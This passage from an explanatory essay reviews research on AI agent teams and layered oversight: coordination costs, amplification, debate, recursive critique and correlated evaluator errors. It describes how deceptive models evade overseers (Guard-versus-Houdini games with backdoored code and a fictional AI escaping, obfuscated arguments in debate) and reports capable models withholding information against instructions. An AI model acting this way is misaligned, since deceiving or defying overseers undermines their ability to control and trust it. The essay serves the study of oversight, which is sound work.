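| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
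| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The records of individual attempts suggest why. A single agent built a wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work. On financial questions, agents in a team could read news, company filings and operating data separately, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and did not get far with any of them.

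Kim and colleagues also measured how often agents contradicted themselves or their own premises. The rate was between 12.3% and 18.7% in the baseline, 9.1% under an orchestrator, 11.5% with debate, and 16.8% in independent teams, where nobody compared the answers. Agents in hybrid teams misread messages, received conflicting assignments or lost track of the current state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone. Comparing reports catches contradictions, but more channels between agents also give them more ways to get confused.

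From the averages for each kind of team, Kim and colleagues fitted a law for the number of turns that *n* agents need:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

A power law for the number of turns gives about 24 for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Because its exponent is greater than 1, each additional agent adds more turns than the one before. The researchers concluded that with a fixed budget, the agents have too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

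### How far to trust the ceiling

The ceiling of three or four agents depends on the fixed token budget. If 4,800 tokens have to cover 7.2 turns, each turn gets about 670. If they have to cover the 157 turns of a team of ten, each gets about 31, which is hardly enough for a sentence or two. A fixed budget is a good way to test whether teams use computation better than single agents do, but a developer can buy more tokens. Giving the team of ten 670 tokens per turn would take about 22 times the budget. The law then describes a rising cost, and whether to pay it depends on what the extra agents contribute.

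Some of the turns are also due to the experiment's settings. Kim and colleagues ran decentralised teams with three agents, three rounds of debate and three steps per round, which allows up to 27 turns, and measured 26.1. The overhead would probably have been different with another limit on rounds. The number of turns also varied widely among teams of the same size, from 11.4 for three independent agents to 26.1 for three that debated.

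The study tested teams of up to nine agents, so its figure of 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, which doesn't fit a hard ceiling of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from larger teams, and its debating teams peaked at a smaller size.

The statistical analysis also doesn't show that overhead lowers performance. In a regression on all 260 configurations, the direct effect of overhead had a p-value of 0.611, which means that a pattern at least this strong would often appear by chance even if overhead had no effect. The test was also weak because Kim and colleagues used a single overhead value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate overhead from the other differences between the teams. A simple statistical model with only the AI models' intelligence, the number of tools and the number of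 agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out data. Adding the coordination measures and their interactions with other variables raised this to 37.3%.

Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that teams stop helping when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They reran their regression to allow for having only six benchmarks, and separately corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Only the single agent's success rate remained significant in both checks. Its coefficient is positive, which mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The p-value for the variable measuring whether extra agents help less as that success rate rises went from 0.004 to 0.105 after allowing for the small number of benchmarks.

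The threshold has some separate support, having correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and chance alone would produce some of the same pattern, because an agent that happened to do badly on those tasks leaves more room for a team to look better. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

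Used this way, the regression chose the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models, however, it always predicted that hybrid teams would be best, but other designs were best each time.

If the threshold holds up, it conflicts with Becker and Murphy's model, in which more general knowledge makes the best team larger. This may be because their knowledgeable workers become more productive by specialising, whereas a more capable AI model needs less help and cannot learn anything from its copies.

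### Why eight agents is not the best team size

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size more directly. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, using the same model and instructions. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents (six for a cinema booking system), then rose. They call this lowest point the empirical optimum.

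Tokens per agent do not measure the total tokens an application uses, however. Suppose a job needs 64 units of tokens for reading the instructions and planning, regardless of the number of agents, and *n* agents use another *n*² units talking to one another. The total is then 64 + *n*², or 64/*n* + *n* per agent. One agent uses 65 units. Eight agents use only 16 each, the lowest possible amount, but they use 128 in total, almost twice as many as one agent. Each agent's share is lower only because the total is divided among more agents.

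Total tokens kept rising with the number of agents in the experiment, so a single agent used the fewest. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it built a better application or finished sooner, but Wu and colleagues do not report quality or time for the different team sizes. Past the low point in tokens per agent, total tokens grow faster than the number of agents. This fits the idea that coordination takes more tokens per agent as teams grow, although Wu and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the tokens agents spent on coordination from those they spent on the work.

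They then tested a way to limit communication, the Surgical Team Model, named after an idea of Brooks's. A coordinator assigns work to specialists, who mostly communicate through it, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents. On five applications, it completed 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing framework for teams of agents. But it also used four times as many tokens, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better organisation. Compared with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, it completed 86% of the functions instead of 82%, used about the same number of tokens, and took a third longer.

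### Larger groups and agents that do not share

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studies groups closer in size to the evaluator tree. Venkatesh and Cui tested groups of 8 to 512 agents in seven layouts, including trees, and gave larger groups more work. Across more than 1.5 million interactions, they recorded when an agent delegated a task, revised a claim, contradicted another agent or merged several lines of reasoning into one. Delegation and contradiction kept increasing as the groups grew, but merging did not keep pace, which they call an integration bottleneck.

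In an evaluator tree, this would mean that after one evaluator finds a contradiction, some evaluator also has to work out which claim is wrong and tell the others. Venkatesh and Cui tested a system that makes agents merge their work when the gap between new branches and merges becomes too wide. It improved success rates, most of all where the gap was largest. Developers could use the same rule in an evaluator tree by letting a report move up only after someone has settled its contradictions.

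Coordination can also fail in very small teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code do worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate.

Inability explains only some of these failures. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication between agents to separate inability from unwillingness, and found that several of the more capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that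 lacked the skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

The agents that withheld information did not follow their instructions, which is loss of control in the narrow sense. Perfect monitoring would expose this and so remove some of the coordination losses that researchers measure in AI teams. The losses that arise because models lack the skill to coordinate would remain.

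### From teams of workers to trees of evaluators

Most of these experiments involve agents that produce something together. Agents that edit the same program have to keep talking to avoid breaking each other's work. Evaluators can't change the finished document they read, so they only need to find out whether its parts agree. An evaluator tree should therefore need much less communication than a team of workers. If the law for turns applied to 585 evaluators, they would need about 160,000 turns, or 275 each. In the tree, each evaluator reads eight items and writes one report.

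A centralised team, in which one agent checks the work of three others, resembles the lowest two layers of an evaluator tree. Its success in reducing contradictions suggests that checking may also work in those layers, where the checker reads reports only one step away from the evidence. It is little evidence that the human could notice a contradiction after three rounds of summarising.

The experiments also included teams with an orchestrator weaker than the agents below it, like a human whose evaluators know more than she does. On the web research benchmark, mixed teams from all three companies did slightly better when the weaker model directed stronger ones than the reverse, with success rates of 42% and 37% for Anthropic's models. Using strong models in both roles would have helped most of these teams much more. A weak root may therefore do less harm than weak evaluators, though differences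 of two to five points on 100 tasks are small.

The ceiling of three or four agents is doubtful for AI teams because it assumes a fixed budget. That assumption is realistic for the human, because developers can't give her more hours. If she has 90 minutes, takes 7.5 minutes to read each report and spends a minute comparing each pair of reports, she can manage at most eight reports.

The differences between tasks are the result most likely to carry over, but not in a simple way. A document of separate findings, like the financial questions, divides easily among evaluators. A long mathematical proof is more like the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before and every team did worse than a single agent, but a proof is easier to divide once it is written. If each step states exactly what it relies on, one evaluator can check step 2,000 by assuming that the earlier steps are correct,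 while others check those. The tree is more likely to miss errors in an ordinary report, where a conclusion may depend on a number 200 pages earlier without citing it.

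## How deep evaluator trees have been run, and what limited them

A tree that checks 4,096 claims needs four layers if each evaluator handles eight items. The first proposals for supervising AI through layers of assistants described far deeper hierarchies, but tests of the idea have used between one and three layers of judgement.

### Proposals that set no limit on depth

In step *k* of recursive reward modelling, the agent from step *k* − 1 helps the user evaluate a new, more capable agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gives the example of training an agent to write novels. The user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, so the user can train the assistants in the same way.

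The procedure sets no limit on *k*. As *k* grows, the assistants do more of the evaluation, which is how the proposal deals with the user's limited time and expertise. Leike's team left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them. The user also has to split up the evaluation without leaving anything out, because a new agent may do anything in a respect that nobody assesses.

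Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly and repeat the process with the improved model. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the first model learns to imitate the person doing small tasks, and the next learns to imitate the person working with that first model, which amounts to a tree of depth 2. Each repetition comes closer to imitating a very large tree. Greater depth therefore requires more rounds of training, but nobody has to wait for reports to pass up through the layers. Developers discard the tree after training, and the trained model may solve the problem in a completely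 different way from the tree.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. A program broke down the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can break down real ones.

If all goes well, amplification produces a model that approximates a huge team of copies of one person. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines such a team exactly. Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, in a tree of unlimited depth. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

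HCH leaves out most of the limits that economists study. All the members are the same person, so they share goals, and no layer contains an expert who knows more than the others. Time does not count either, because Hugh's clock has to stop while a branch works on his question, as a reader noted under the post. Another reader asked what a smaller version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

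That tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh. If everyone asked all ten questions at once, the answer would take ten days. If each question depended on the answer to the one before, it would take about three million years.

Christiano's guess also assumed that the copies can send each other pointers, which are references to something stored elsewhere. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a person who consults an agent gets back an answer and a pointer to the agent as it was at that moment. She can use the pointer later to ask that agent follow-up questions, or include it in a message to someone else. A short message can then stand for any amount of material, so message length stops being a limit, as long as somebody further up thinks to open the pointer. This requires saving the agent's state, which is possible for a program but not for a person.

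### Two layers of people

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break reasoning into small pieces, also ran a small tree of this kind with people (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, using short quotations from the review (depth 1) or subclaims that each had their own quotations (depth 2). A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges thought that every step probably held.

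Judges who saw a claim with no argument performed at chance. Accuracy over 49 reviews was 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. However, Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the results, aiming to let few false claims through. Three other sets of rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Ought does not claim that the second layer improved on the first.

With one set of rules, the tree accepted nine false claims. In most of these cases, judges overlooked missing evidence, and in most the individual steps were also too complicated. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", and the judges could not know that the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence was spread over a text of up to 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not find a 200-character quotation that made this clear. Longer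 messages would have helped here, but not where judges failed to notice a gap in an argument they had in front of them.

Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would settle more claims reliably, including claims about whole collections of books. This is difficult because every step must hold. In the depth-2 trees, a claim rested on about three subclaims. If that pattern continued, a depth-5 tree would have about 150 steps. Judges who wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps would reject nearly four out of five true claims.

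### Critiques of critiques

Another way to add layers is to have each one criticise the layer below. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested up to three levels of critics. Two people answer a question, and a first-level critic reads both answers and gives a verdict with reasons. A second-level critic reads the answers and two first-level critiques. A third-level critic reads the same material plus two second-level critiques.

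In the first experiment, 32 graduates criticised each other's answers. In the second, language models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and the graduates judged only the last stage. The table gives people's accuracy at each level.

| Who wrote the material | Task | People answering alone | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
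| People | School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder mathematics | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Harder mathematics | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder English | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Harder English | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

A third-level verdict takes about as much work as seven plain answers. On the school mathematics questions, using that work for critique gave better results than taking a majority vote of seven people who answered separately, which was right 86% of the time. But with 64 questions per task, the third level gained only two questions in mathematics and four in English. When people judged AI, accuracy fell at the third level in three cases out of four.

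The first level is more encouraging, because people could judge a model that was better at the task than they were. On the harder mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B got 63% right and people alone got 44%, but people who had read two of the model's answers got 69%.

The critics in this experiment also had an advantage over the evaluators in the running example, because they saw everything the levels below had produced and lost nothing to summarizing. They had more to read but did not take longer, perhaps because the important steps were already marked in the earlier critiques.

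Language models mostly gained less when they criticised their own material without people. On hard questions, the first level raised the accuracy of two small models by 2 to 5 points in mathematics and science, and by 14 to 15 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The next two levels together added at most about one point, and they lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. Splitting the results by the critic's inputs shows why. If both inputs to the third level were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer 1.3% of the time. If both were right, it kept the right answer 98.9% of the time, and if they disagreed, it chose correctly 52% of the time. Such a layer corrects almost no errors and introduces almost none, so by the criterion in Zhong's model it is hardly worth adding. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may criticise better.

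### Chains of trust between models

In the experiments above, everyone tried to get the right answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied oversight of a model that tries to deceive its overseer. In nested scalable oversight, people use a weak model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. A failure at any level breaks the chain.

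They treat each step as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, the Houdini. As in chess, both have an Elo rating, and the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are their ratings at this particular game. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Taking more steps makes each one easier but requires the Guard to win more games. Suppose that an extra point of general ability raises a model's rating by one point in either role. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, and let *a* be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

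$$\left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Extra levels help only if the game favours the Guard. Otherwise, one step is best, even though its chance of success is poor. If the Guard has an overwhelming advantage, the best number of steps approaches Δ ln(10)/400, or one step for about every 174 points of the gap Δ.

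Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Guard must spot a program with a hidden malicious function, and in Wargames it must keep a fictional AI from escaping. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps.

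| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | How the best number of steps changes as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | It rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | It rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | It rises to two, then falls back to one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | It rises |

The figure for Debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Backdoor Code behaves differently because extra ability helps the Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide their backdoors any better.

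The models played only single steps. Engels and colleagues calculated the chances for longer chains by multiplying, which assumes that the steps are independent. They also told the Houdinis to deceive, which may be a poor guide to how a model deceives without being told to. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, such as GPT-4o. The formula implies that a chain can have a best length, but the percentages depend on games much simpler than real oversight.

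### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate is meant to let a judge check a very long argument by reading a small part of it. Two systems defend opposite answers, and the honest one points to the step where the other's argument fails. They then argue about that step until the dispute comes down to something the judge can decide. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that human debaters could defeat this method by building arguments for a wrong answer that contained a fatal error nobody could find, including the debaters themselves. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

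They use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. Mathematicians know that this very large number is not prime, but nobody has factorised it. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number *X*, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor. She can only reply that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her argument.

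Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, since a proof that a number is not prime looks very different from a bluff about its factors. But they found the same problem in ordinary physics questions, where the two sides were much harder to tell apart. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support his answer, and that would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues for the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. In the end he either defends something true or has enough false assumptions to prove what he likes.

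The evaluators in a tree read every step between them, so they don't need a debater to tell them where to look, but they still have to recognise a bad step when they see it. Suppose an argument has 4,096 steps, all of which must hold, and each looks 99.9% certain. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is under 2%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the evaluators would have to know that each step has only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of error. In one honest argument about physics, the judge needed to be at least 99% confident about single steps to side with the honest debater.

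Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check in full or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification, and they think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

Later work has tried to find out how much of this can be avoided. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long for the AI to write out in steps a person can judge. If writing it out squared the number of steps, for example, a million steps would become a trillion.

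The UK's AI Security Institute describes the problem of obfuscated arguments as an imbalance of effort, since a dishonest debater can, with little effort, set a problem that takes the honest one much more effort to solve. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate is meant to correct the imbalance. One system breaks the claim into parts, and the other only has to give each part a probability, so it does not have to find the flaw. The proof that honesty can win assumes that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The result is theoretical and does not show that obfuscated arguments are no longer a problem in practice.

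### What stopped each experiment

The next table counts layers of judgement, so people who only answer a question do not count as a layer.

| Experiment | Layers run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problems, Christiano and colleagues | One split per training round | None, but a program did the splitting |
| Film reviews, Ought | 2 | Message length and knowledge |
| People judging people, Wen and colleagues | 3 | Cost, since accuracy was still rising |
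| People judging AI, Wen and colleagues | 3 | Knowledge |
| AI judging itself, Wen and colleagues | 3 | Knowledge |
| Oversight games, Engels and colleagues | 1 played, up to 20 calculated | Honesty and knowledge |
| Physics debates, Barnes and Christiano | 1, at the end of a long argument | Knowledge, and the cost of checking every step |

Monitoring the evaluators' effort would have made little difference to most of these results. It might have helped at Ought, where judges of the same step disagreed widely and some of them may have read carelessly. But even a careful judge could not have seen the parts of the review that nobody quoted.

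Monitoring honesty would matter much more in the oversight games, because a superior who could see that the Houdini was lying would not need a Guard. It would also settle a debate in which one side knowingly argues for a wrong answer. It would not help if whoever makes an obfuscated argument believes it, as mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years. The arguer, the evaluators and the human could then all be honest and the conclusion still be false.

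### When evaluators make the same mistakes

A developer who does not trust one evaluator can add others and average their verdicts. Suppose *n* evaluators judge the same thing, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*, so the panel is worth only

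$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent evaluators. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.25, no panel is ever worth more than four.

| Correlation *r* | 3 evaluators | 8 evaluators | 64 evaluators | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 64 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If a developer had eight evaluators check every claim in the running example, the bottom layer would grow from 512 evaluators to 4,096. With a correlation of 0.25, each claim would get the equivalent of about three independent checks. The formula also applies across branches when the human wants to know how good the whole document is.

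The last row of the table is close to what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families had an average correlation of 0.77, so asking all three was equivalent to asking about 1.2 independent forecasters. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study, and surprising outcomes can make all forecasters wrong together. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation.

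Other studies measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. This differs from the *r* in the formula, but it also suggests that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. Every pair of models on the first set of tests and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance would predict when both models were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that were more accurate, came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size.

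Earlier, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% would have settled on the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how shared errors affect a vote. On legal questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models would have lowered the vote's score even without shared errors, but independent errors would have been spread over several wrong answers, and a vote could have overcome many of them.

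Developers can make evaluators' errors less correlated by using models from different companies or by giving evaluators different evidence. Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because the best models from each company are the most likely to share the mistakes that remain. A human at the root may not share those mistakes, but if every evaluator in the bottom layer wrongly accepted a claim, it will not appear among the problems in her eight reports.
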